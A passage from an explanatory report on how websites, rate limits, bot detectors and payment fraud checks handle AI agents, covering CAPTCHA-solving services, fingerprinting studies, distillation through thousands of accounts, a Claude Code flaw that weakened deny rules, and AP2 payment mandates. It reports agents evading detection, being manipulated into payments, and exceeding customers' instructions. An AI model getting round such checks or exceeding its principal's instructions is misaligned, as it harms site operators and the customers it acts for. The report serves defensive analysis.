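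The agents had contributed indirectly by writing the code changes that Cockayne was hurrying to review. The measurements also covered only one morning, so they don't rule out the agents as the cause of earlier refusals. Still, if Cockayne had gone by the number of agents alone, Cockayne would next have restricted software that was making no requests. Separate accounts would have made this mistake easier to avoid. A request count can also be a poor measure of what people do, because three clicks may look like a hundred actions.

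### Thousands of accounts

A per-account limit fails in a different way when one actor controls many accounts. The largest well-documented example involves distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies often distill their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. Over 90 days, that would be seven or eight a day, well within what an ordinary customer might use.

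The figures vary widely around the average. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI through "hundreds" of accounts, which implies at least 3,400 exchanges per account. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, so the number of identities in the N × L formula kept growing.

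Many of the requests looked harmless individually. Anthropic saw the pattern when it compared accounts and found tens of thousands of variations on the same prompts, along with shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A lower limit per account would have made the operation more expensive, but it would also have restricted honest customers, and the copiers could have opened more accounts.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI extend the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They describe traffic spread over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers, with software that switches routes when one is blocked. No provider can see all of that traffic, so the agencies recommend that companies compare their records. They also advise checking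 for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests. Whole teams of developers used some of those subscriptions, so one account can represent many people or a small part of one operation.

The account figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar US accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Ordinary scripts could also have run these accounts, so the case is strong evidence about identity splitting but weak evidence about AI agents.

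Moltbook, the social network for agents, is a more direct example, although the agents' operators had hardly any limits to evade there. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's database in January 2026 through a configuration error. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* confirms the ratio of 88 agents per owner and reports that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, because the site had no rate limit on registration. On many sites, the tedium of filling in registration forms implicitly limits the number of accounts. If a person needed two minutes per account, Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

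The 88-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence about how many agents a typical person runs, because a few owners could have used loops to create most of the accounts. The site also could not check that an "agent" was an AI system, and people could post as agents themselves. But the database linked accounts to owners, so Moltbook could have set a limit for each owner, the simplest form of a budget per principal.

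### Inputs too large to check

Size caps usually exist because checking takes time and memory. A program that compares every part of an input with every other part makes 45 comparisons for ten parts and 124,750 for 500. Designers of scanners, online forms and parsers (programs that break text or commands into their parts) therefore stop the check at some maximum, often one they expect no person to reach. Agents can exceed that maximum in ordinary work, as some did when they bundled whole projects into archives too large for a company's scanner.

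The fallback rule then determines what happens. The obvious options are to accept the input, refuse it or ask a person, but some programs check only part of it.

The software in *Finance Agent Benchmark* shows two ways that can happen, though neither is a security control there. When a document is too large, the agent receives an error and can send the document in pieces. A scanner that worked this way might miss something that only shows up when two pieces are put together. When a conversation becomes too long, the software deletes the oldest messages until the rest fits. A scanner that did the same would never check the oldest material.

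Splitting also weakens caps that limit harm directly. Suppose a company's email system refuses attachments over 25 megabytes, and an employee wants to send out a gigabyte of customer records. The employee may give up or ask the IT department, which gives someone a chance to object. An agent might simply respond to the size error by dividing the file into 40 attachments. To prevent this, the company would need to cap the total amount sent as well as the size of each message.

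A programming agent's own safety checks can have the same weakness. In 2026, researchers found that the permission checker in Anthropic's Claude Code stopped enforcing users' prohibitions when an input exceeded a fixed size, and asked for approval instead (Salmon, *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, 2026). VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.90, released on April 1. Anthropic's release notes list a fix for a fallback that weakened prohibitions, but they list it under PowerShell, one of several tools the agent can use to run commands, so the notes alone don't establish that the fix covered the others.

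## Can websites still tell agents from people?

Besides counting requests, many sites try to work out whether each visitor is a person, and then block machines or hold them to stricter limits. If that worked reliably, the invented shop could keep its limit of 60 requests a minute for people and set a different one for agents.

### Puzzles, scores and fingerprints

A CAPTCHA ("completely automated public Turing test to tell computers and humans apart") is a puzzle that people find easy and computers find hard, such as picking out the squares of a photograph that contain a bus. It works only while people are better at the puzzle than computers, and their lead has been shrinking for years. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how software learned to read distorted text and then to recognize pictures, and how Google and Cloudflare then developed checks that don't use a puzzle.

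One such check is a background risk score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 examines the visitor's browser and behavior and returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0, with higher scores for visits that look more human. The site sets a threshold, 0.5 by default, and chooses how to handle visitors who score below it, such as by refusing them or asking for a second login step. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one of four well-known bot checks on 35,786 of them. About 67% of those sites used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of protected sites is higher, because many put their checks on login and checkout pages instead.

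Fingerprinting means collecting small details that together reveal what kind of software is visiting a website. Some come from the network connection, such as the visitor's address and the encryption options its software offers. Others come from the browser, such as fonts, screen size and time zone. Still others come from behavior, such as typing rhythm and mouse movement, which payment companies also use to look for fraud. Details that don't fit together are often the most revealing. In the FP-Agent experiments, Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while pasting text with a keyboard shortcut that Macs don't use.

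### Paying to get past the checks

Some companies pass bot checks for a fee, using software, human workers or both. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services, running each one 100 times on every check it claimed to handle.

| Check | Services offering to pass it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| hCaptcha, easy puzzles | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard puzzles | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 (checkbox or picture puzzle) | 7 of 7 | 100% |
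| Cloudflare Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (risk score) | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, average 23% |

Anyone willing to pay could get the puzzles solved, although one service had trouble with the hard hCaptcha puzzles. Services charged between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 solutions. The ticket buyer with 500 accounts, who could make $60,000 from the tickets, would therefore pay at most $2.50 to have one puzzle solved for each account.

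Puzzles still stop some agents, but often those acting for legitimate users. When Ousat and colleagues asked Perplexity's Comet to log in to their test sites, it declined, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* reports that many agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, although most could easily solve the ones they did attempt. A puzzle can therefore turn away a customer whose agent is cautious but let through a ticket reseller who spends half a cent to get past it.

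Paid services had more trouble getting past the risk score. Three of the seven never reached the threshold of 0.5, and the best succeeded 63% of the time. Ousat and colleagues suggest that a service working from its own computers cannot supply the history that the score depends on. An agent can supply that history if it works in a browser that already has it.

To test this, the researchers ran the same agents in several browsers. In browsers without an established history, reCAPTCHA v3 scored every visit at 0.1 and rejected it. With an established browser and account, the agents got in on at least 18 of 20 attempts, and successful visits scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures came from agents that didn't finish logging in. In another test, agents completed the login 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the language model, but every completed login scored at least 0.9.

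The score in these tests therefore mostly measured how much Google trusted the browser and account. That was a reasonable proxy for a human visitor as long as the browser's owner was the one clicking. Now, when a customer lets an agent use that browser, the agent gets a good score too. By the same logic, a real person with a new computer and a new account might score badly.

The two kinds of check also impose different costs on an attacker. A puzzle costs a little every time, whereas a trusted identity costs more to set up but works repeatedly:

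cost per attempt = setup cost / number of attempts

If an identity cost $50 and lasted for 10,000 attempts, each attempt would cost half a cent, the same as the most expensive puzzle. A site can keep the cost per attempt high by limiting how much each trusted identity may do. If the same $50 identity allowed only 20 attempts, each attempt would cost $2.50.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to test sites with nine combinations of deployed defenses. Two agents, OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, passed every defense when they ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the others failed on sites that combined several checks. "Stealth" modes often made agents easier to detect because their changes to the browser were inconsistent with each other. One of Cloudflare's free tools let even simple scraping programs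 through, probably because they came from a university's IP addresses with a good reputation.

### Agents stand out in the laboratory

Fingerprinting experiments suggest that agents are easy to recognize. Wang and colleagues ran each of their seven agents about 1,000 times and collected 546 sessions from 56 students. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. The classifier often confused agents that shared a computer when it used only browser details. It made almost no mistakes when it used behavior, and none when it used both. The agents typed with gaps of a few milliseconds between keystrokes or filled in whole passages at once, and their mouse pointers jumped straight to each button.

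Wang and colleagues then put Cloudflare's free bot controls on the test site. Their classifier detected all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only one, Manus. The comparison favors the classifier, because it was trained on those seven agents and the researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products. Manus is in Cloudflare's public directory of known bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself.

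The classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When it used behavior on tasks it had trained on, its F1 score was above 0.99. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1. When the researchers trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on a third, the score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised the score to at least 0.93. A shop could train a classifier on its own pages, but would probably have to retrain it whenever the pages or the agents changed.

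In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used behavior to distinguish newer agents from people and from one another with 100% accuracy. They sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. Encryption details alone identified only 77% of visitors correctly and never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent, whose details were almost identical to those of Claude and ChatGPT.

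Two features of that experiment probably made agents easier to tell from people. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so their sessions were more alike than real customers' sessions would be. Four of the six agents also skipped the last page in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages each visitor had opened, so it may have partly learned to recognize visitors who didn't finish.

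### Why the laboratory results don't carry over

A detector's perfect score means less when it was tested on few people. If it makes no mistakes on n people, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 30 people, that is 10%. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on roughly 110 human sessions that it had not trained on, so its false positive rate could be nearly 3%, or higher in a more varied group than students at one university.

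Rates that low still matter, because people greatly outnumber agents on most sites. Suppose agents make 2 of every 1,000 visits, close to the estimate for web requests in general, and a detector catches 99% of agents but wrongly flags 1% of people. Then

share of flagged visitors who are agents = (0.99 × 0.002) / (0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 17%

In a million visits, the detector would flag 1,980 agents and 9,980 people. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2% for agents to make up even half of those flagged. Few shops would block five customers to stop one agent, so a sensible operator would set the threshold much higher and miss more agents. This tradeoff rarely arises in laboratory studies. In the FP-Agent data, for example, agent sessions outnumbered human ones by about 13 to 1.

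Behavior also takes time to observe. Wang and colleagues' classifier stopped getting more accurate after about one minute when it used both browser and behavioral details, and after about three minutes when it used behavior alone. Most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. A detector that needs three minutes may be good enough to block an agent's next visit, but it won't prevent a purchase that takes two minutes.

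These experiments also mostly involved agents that weren't trying to hide. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent that was trying to hide, and the published agent detectors they tested classified its behavior as human.

Some of the evidence comes from companies that sell detection software. Roundtable, one of these companies, tested five background detection tools on 150 automated sessions, a third of which came from AI agents. The tools caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's own product caught the most. Roundtable did not measure how often the tools would flag real people, so a tool that flagged everybody would have scored 100%.

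Websites block a good deal of harmless automation. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the home pages of 10,000 leading websites with four automated browser setups of the kind researchers use to study privacy and security. Of these sites, 15.2% blocked a version of Chromium (the browser on which Google Chrome is based) that runs without a visible window, while about 7% blocked each of the other three setups. The researchers traced 82% of the blocks to bot detection. Three-quarters of the sites that blocked only the windowless browser let it in after the label that identifies it was changed.

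The evidence suggests that deployed checks are good at stopping simple automation and automation that openly identifies itself. They are much worse at stopping an agent that uses a customer's own browser, even when the agent doesn't try to hide. Better fingerprinting could close some of that gap, especially for operators with the resources to collect behavioral data and keep retraining their classifiers.

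### Checking how someone answers

Survey companies pay people to fill in questionnaires, and they add attention checks, such as "Choose 'strongly disagree' to show that you are reading this," to catch those who click at random. Using these checks as a proxy for care made sense when the main risk was boredom, but agents don't get bored. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, published in PNAS in 2025, describes an AI respondent built by the political scientist Sean Westwood. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

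Westwood's result shows what an agent can do but does not measure how many survey answers already come from agents. It also means that a survey company could add ten more attention checks and screen out mainly tired people. If a person passes each check with probability 0.98 and an agent with probability 0.998, and the checks are independent, ten checks would reject about 18% of people and 2% of agents.

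In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked at how visitors do a task instead of whether they get it right. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology experiments, to about 100 people and to agents running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one task, players choose cards from four decks with different risks. The final score is the result, while the process includes how often a player stays with a deck after winning. People and agents did equally well at CAPTCHA puzzles but clicked on the squares in different patterns.

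The researchers measured the difference with AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier will rate a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. On the 13 tasks where agents performed about as well as people, a classifier given only the results averaged 0.55, while one given the process averaged 0.88.

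An AUC of 0.88 is still too low to justify blocking people based on one task, because the classifier would rank about 12 of every 100 human-agent pairs in the wrong order. Combining several tasks would probably help, but each can take up to a minute. Survey respondents might accept that if the company paid them for the time, but online shoppers probably wouldn't.

Rmus and colleagues also used three of the tasks to test whether models could learn to imitate the human process. A separate classifier labeled at most 20% of the original agents' sessions as human. When the researchers trained other models to match statistics of human behavior, such as how often people switch decks, the classifier labeled 66% of their sessions as human on average, and 90.5% for the largest model. The average fell to 39% when the classifier used aspects of behavior left out of the training. On a different task,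 it fell to 20%, barely above the 17% for models trained only to copy people's choices.

That is encouraging for a site that can keep inventing new tasks, but less so for one that uses the same task for years, since an attacker could train for it. Newer models have since replaced the three that the original agents used, and they may behave differently. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in telling people from machines. Two of them founded Roundtable, which sells a detection product of the same name.

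### When "human or bot?" is the wrong question

A detector that sorts visitors into humans and bots has no category for AI agents. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, three of the four classifiers trained to make that choice mistook 30% to 39% of agent sessions for human ones. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their classifiers recognized every agent. The bots in the training data were simulated, but the people and agents were real. The extra category lets a site give agents their own limits or send them to a different page, but it doesn't identify what an agent is there to do.

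| | Honest purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A customer buying printer ink | A worker paid to solve puzzles for a ticket reseller |
| Agent | A customer's shopping assistant | A program copying the shop's price list |

A detector that could perfectly tell people from agents would admit both people in this table and reject both agents, which would be the wrong decision in two of the four cases. The shop wants to know whether a visitor is copying its prices, and the ticket seller wants to know how many tickets a buyer already has.

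Some sites still need to tell humans from bots. A survey company needs answers from people, and an agent spoils the data even if its user is honest and only wants to save time. Psychology experiments also need human participants, as do forums whose members want to talk to one another. These sites have good reason to pay for better detection and accept some false positives. A shop has less reason, because it earns the same from a sale whether a person or an agent places the order.

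### Agents that identify themselves

A website that admits some agents needs to know which agent is making a request. Traditionally, a bot identifies itself with a line of text, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, uses a cryptographic signature instead. The company that runs an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

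Companies that check signatures seem to have adopted the standard faster than the agents that would have to sign. Wang and colleagues report that many detection companies now support it. According to Xu and colleagues, Google's reCAPTCHA uses the signatures as one way to recognize agents, and Visa's system for authorizing agents' purchases is built on the standard. But at least four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested (OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern) did not use it. Even agents that do use it can choose which requests to sign.

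Because signing is voluntary, an agent posing as a person can leave the signature out. An unsigned request might come from a person, from an honest agent whose developer hasn't adopted the standard, or from an agent whose operator is hiding it. Honest developers will also be less likely to declare their agents if doing so mostly gets the agents blocked. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only the agent in its public directory, and many sites turned away Gundelach and colleagues' browser because of its label.

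Signatures can still be useful if enough honest agents adopt them and sites let those agents in. Suppose 900 honest agents and 100 harmful ones visit a site. If none sign, blocking every agent turns away all 900 honest ones. If 90% of the honest agents sign and none of the harmful ones do, the site can admit the 810 that signed and block the other 190, of which only 90 are honest. The site would still need fingerprinting to detect the unsigned agents.

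Xu and colleagues also point out that a valid signature proves only which key signed the request, so the visitor could be a person or a simple script rather than an agent. The key normally belongs to the company that runs the agent, not to whoever gave it the task. If 10,000 fans use the same shopping assistant, the ticket seller may see 10,000 requests signed with one company's key. A limit of four tickets per key would leave nearly all of those fans without any, but having no limit would let a reseller use the same assistant to buy hundreds. The seller needs some way to count the customers using the key, such as an account, a payment card or an anonymous credential that shows each order comes from a distinct person.

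## Do fraud checks work when an agent makes the purchase?

When someone pays by card online, the shop, its payment processor and the bank that issued the card may each use software to estimate how likely the purchase is to be fraudulent. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the purchase may fail, go to an employee for review or require an extra step, such as entering a code sent to the cardholder's phone.

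Fraud-detection software looks for theft by comparing the buyer's behavior with records of how legitimate customers and thieves shop, but an AI agent making a legitimate purchase often behaves like the thieves in those records.

### Signals that an honest agent distorts

Velocity is the number of purchases per unit of time on one card, account or device. Thieves tend to spend quickly, before the owner notices, and they test stolen card numbers with bursts of small payments. An agent told to buy supplies for a birthday party might also pay six shops in two minutes. The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that agents can legitimately send, within seconds, the run of payment requests that fraud systems associate with a compromised account. Failed payments can lead to still more requests. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the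 Bank of England's staff blog, warns that agents may retry transactions in unexpected ways and send too many requests.

Device and location can make a legitimate purchase look fraudulent or a fraudulent one look legitimate. A bank has more confidence in a purchase from a phone it has seen before, in the city where the customer lives. If an agent runs in a distant data center, its purchase looks like one made by a thief with a stolen card number. If it runs in the customer's own browser, the purchase looks safe even when someone has hijacked the agent with a planted instruction. Banks have been able to recognize older bots partly because, as Digital Transactions (2026) notes, those bots don't come from the customer's device.

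Typing and mouse movements help detect fraud because a cardholder usually types a familiar address fluently, while a thief may paste it from a list. An agent fills in the whole form at once. If it buys through an API, there is no typing or mouse movement to measure, and the bank needs a rule for the missing data. Treating missing data as suspicious blocks legitimate purchases by agents, but ignoring it gives thieves a reason to use the API too.

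Agents also move through a shop differently from human customers. People browse, read reviews and go back to compare sizes, whereas a thief may go straight to the gift cards and pay. An agent that has already compared products elsewhere also goes straight to one product and pays.

Other signals should still work. A parcel going to the cardholder's usual address is as reassuring as before, whoever placed the order. FICO, which sells fraud software, goes beyond the evidence in *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* when it says velocity no longer works as a signal. Velocity can still separate thieves from honest customers wherever nearly all the honest customers are people.

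### How a few agents can swamp an alert

Suppose a payment processor handles 100,000 purchases a day, of which 1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. A velocity rule flags 50% of the fraud and 0.1% of the 99,000 honest purchases. That makes 500 correct flags and 99 wrong ones:

share of flags that are right = 500 / (500 + 99) ≈ 83%

Agents then come to make 5% of the honest purchases, or 4,950 a day, and they always trip the rule. The other 94,050 honest purchases still produce about 94 wrong flags, so

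share of flags that are right = 500 / (500 + 4,950 + 94) ≈ 9%

The rule catches the same amount of fraud as before, but ten of every eleven purchases it flags are now honest. Even if agents made only 0.4% of honest purchases, half the flags would be wrong. These results depend heavily on the assumption that agents always trip the rule. If only one agent purchase in ten tripped it, 46% of flags would be correct at the original share of agent purchases.

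The processor could loosen the rule until it no longer flags agents. Suppose the new limit flags only 20 honest purchases but catches just 10% of the fraud, because most thieves buy about as fast as the agents do.

| | Before agents | With agents | With agents and a looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Honest purchases flagged | 99 | 5,044 | 20 |
| Fraudulent purchases missed | 500 | 500 | 900 |
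| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 9% | 83% |

Loosening the rule returns the share of correct flags to 83% but lets 400 more frauds through each day, so a manager who watched only that share would wrongly think the problem had gone away. At $100 each, the extra frauds cost $40,000 a day, and in return the processor stops flagging 5,024 honest purchases. Loosening the rule therefore pays only if each wrong flag costs more than about $8. That break-even cost would rise over time, because thieves who had been buying faster than the new limit could slow down to stay under it.

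### What anyone has measured

A false decline is an honest purchase that a fraud check refuses. In *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026*, Krauss (2026) reports that Roberta Del Monte Radford of Airbnb told a merchants' conference that a false decline can cost a business all the customer's future spending there. Krauss, who works for the payment company Stripe, also reports that Ashley Furniture concluded its fraud rules would not be enough when it began selling through agents. That was a prediction, and Krauss gives no rate of false declines. In *Agentic Commerce*, a post for the Merchant Risk Council, Thoma (2026) argues that fixed thresholds work poorly when both attackers and honest agents adapt, but doesn't measure the effect either. Thoma's employer, AtData, sells identity checks.

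Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports that malicious transactions started by bots rose 25% in six months, and 40% in the United States. Visa, which sells a system for verifying agents, doesn't give the totals behind those percentages or separate AI agents from simpler bots. The article also cites a rise of more than 450% in underground posts mentioning "AI Agent", which measures criminals' interest but not their success.

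Central banks and international bodies have less commercial interest, but they haven't measured the problem either. Munday discusses how payment systems might need to change. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe a tension between AI systems whose output varies and authorization rules that must give the same answer every time. They also warn that many agents acting alike could disturb the payment system as a whole.

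Agents appear to make few purchases. FICO cites a projection of $1.7 trillion in agent commerce by 2030, but participants at a July 2026 discussion recorded in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) were more cautious. They noted that volumes on x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services, had fallen substantially, that incentives may have inflated the early numbers, and that an OpenAI pilot had ended. HUMAN Security also found that only 2.1% of agent traffic reached checkout and payment pages. Most shops are therefore probably far below the 5% in the example, though some could already be near 0.4%.

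The most detailed test of fraud detection for agents is *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), by two researchers at Gordon AI. It simulates agents that buy online services from other software, using prices and failure rates from real payments. The researchers created 20 types of fraud and set their detectors to flag at most about 10% of honest sessions. The detectors flagged 6.5% of honest sessions and did no better than chance on eight of the fraud types.

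Velocity was one of the weak signals. The detectors flagged 11% of the sessions in which agents broke a velocity limit. With only 37 sessions, that is too close to 6.5% to mean much. But when the detectors compared the size of a payment with the same agent's past spending, they caught 90% of payments over the agent's limit. A bank might therefore still find unusual spending by building a history for each agent, even if all agents are fast.

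Fraud by genuine sellers was harder to find. When sellers charged 15% to 70% more than the price they had quoted, the detectors flagged 3% of the sessions. But 14.6% of honest purchases also cost over 15% more than the quote, so catching more of the overcharging would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of honest traffic. Identity checks didn't help because the sellers were who they claimed to be.

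These results don't carry over directly to card payments. The median real payment was $0.007, and the payments were irreversible. A human review would have cost about $1, or 143 times the median payment. The real payments also came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of them. Still, unlike most claims in this field, the results include an error rate for honest customers.

### Banks that block agents

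Some banks are keeping agents out while better methods develop. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that large US banks were restricting agents' access to customer accounts. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios had reported that some agents appeared to exceed customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this.

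In November, JPMorgan Chase was blocking purchases by agents that had been given a customer's credit card number. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Whether an agent's purchase goes through therefore depends on which bank issued the card.

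Stripe gets legitimate purchases past such blocks by giving the agent a virtual card that works once. Merchants told the Journal that the card counts as a commercial card, which costs them more to accept.

### Checking permission instead of behavior

The main alternative to judging a purchase by the buyer's behavior is to check whether the customer allowed it. Most research on agent payments already takes this approach, according to the literature review in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026). Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent's identity and intent. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokens, which are substitute numbers for the customer's chosen card, as PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

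Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives the most detailed public account of the idea. It is built around the mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. AP2 uses a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money. It defines an open mandate as one that states limits before anyone has chosen a particular cart, and a closed mandate as one that authorizes a single finalized purchase.

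Suppose a customer wants ink for an old printer, will pay up to $40, and doesn't want to wait at the computer. Under AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. One describes the ink, and the other sets the $40 limit and names the card.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the limits to the customer. The customer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
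3. The customer leaves. The agent finds the ink for $34 and fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the shop's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the items or the price.
5. The company that holds the customer's card details checks the signatures and confirms that $34 is within the limit. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
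6. The shop checks that the closed mandate matches its cart and the customer's description of the ink. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same cart.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts, which either side can use as evidence in a dispute.

If the customer stays at the computer, the process is simpler because they approve the finished cart directly. A shop can also switch to this process partway through. For example, if it can't tell whether the ink meets the customer's description, it can return an error that brings the customer, whose money is at stake, back to decide.

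None of these checks depends on how fast the agent types or how many shops it has visited. The $40 limit, like NIST's cap on failed logins, holds at any speed. Ordinary programs must carry out the checks, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. But the specification relies partly on the agent not to use one open mandate for several purchases. Under the security requirements in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), the receiving companies must reject reused mandates and enforce any total budget. Otherwise an agent could use a single $40 mandate to spend $40 at each of fifty shops.

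Mandates would reduce the velocity rule's false alarms, but only to the extent that honest agents adopt them. If 80% of the 4,950 agent purchases carried valid mandates and the processor exempted those from the rule, 990 would still trip it. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 9% to 32%. If thieves also obtained mandates for 100 of the 500 frauds that the rule used to catch, the exemption would let those 100 through, and the share would be 27%.

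### What a valid mandate leaves open

Thieves could obtain mandates because these signatures, like those on web requests, identify only a key. Someone who takes over a customer's account and enrolls a new phone may be able to sign mandates that pass every check. The thief can then give instructions to a well-known agent that is working as its maker intended. Banks would still need to look for signs of a stolen account when someone enrolls a device, and a velocity rule might work better on new enrollments than at checkout.

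Fraudsters can also deceive the honest user or the agent. Visa describes counterfeit shops built to attract shopping agents, with prices far below the market rate and pages that pass automated security checks. A customer who authorized "the cheapest compatible ink, up to $40" has authorized a purchase from such a shop. The limit caps the loss at $40 per customer, but if 10,000 customers use copies of the same assistant and the shop fools every copy, the total loss is $400,000.

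AP2 protects a mandate after someone signs it, but the product pages, search results and messages that shaped the purchase come before the signature. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested the protocol's first version, notes that correct signatures don't make that information trustworthy. Aviv and colleagues examined the current version and cataloged 48 threats, eight of which scored as high-risk in at least one arrangement of the system. They built working attacks covering all eight, along with defenses. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so they attacked a system of their own. Their results show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would happen.

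The risk also depends on which AI model the agent uses. The security company Zscaler tested 26 models in controlled conditions and manipulated four of them into making payments, according to *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* by Callsign, which sells fraud prevention to banks. This suggests that choosing the model carefully would stop many such attacks, though an attacker could try again with different wording.

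An agent can also spend money badly without any fraud. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a hypothetical agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the customer set, but with only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. A human travel agent would have assumed that the customer needed enough time to make the connection, so the customer never put this in the instructions. The mandate records only explicit limits, so it omits this requirement.

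Customers could write longer mandates, but every added condition takes effort and raises the chance that the agent finds nothing to buy. Goodwin suggests asking for confirmation when a purchase involves an unusual merchant or amount. This check would catch a $4,000 flight more easily than a cheap flight with a bad connection.

### Who bears the loss

Under US law, the answer depends on how the customer paid and whether the agent had authority. Suppose the ink agent ignores its instructions and spends $400.

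If the money came straight from a bank account, the customer will probably bear the loss. Federal regulations (eCFR) protect consumers against unauthorized transfers, but their definition excludes transfers by a person whom the consumer gave the means to access the account, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. Goodwin reads this exclusion as covering an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. However, the exclusion refers to a "person", so a court might first have to decide whether that includes the company behind the agent.

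A customer tricked by a fraudster is in a better position. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explain that someone tricked into sharing account details has not legally "furnished" them. A customer who gives a login to a fake shopping assistant should therefore keep the protection. It is less clear whether the protection applies when a customer gives the login to a genuine assistant that a fraudster later hijacks.

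With a credit card, the purchase counts as authorized if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin considers that standard broad enough to cover many agents that exceed their instructions. Visa promises that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized charges, but applying that promise also requires deciding whether the agent had authority. Customers can still dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the bank refunds the customer and, in practice, the merchant loses the money. Goodwin expects some customers to report a failed delivery when they simply dislike the agent's choice.

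Businesses have less protection. If a company and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorized it. An agent with access to that procedure can therefore commit the company to a bad transfer.

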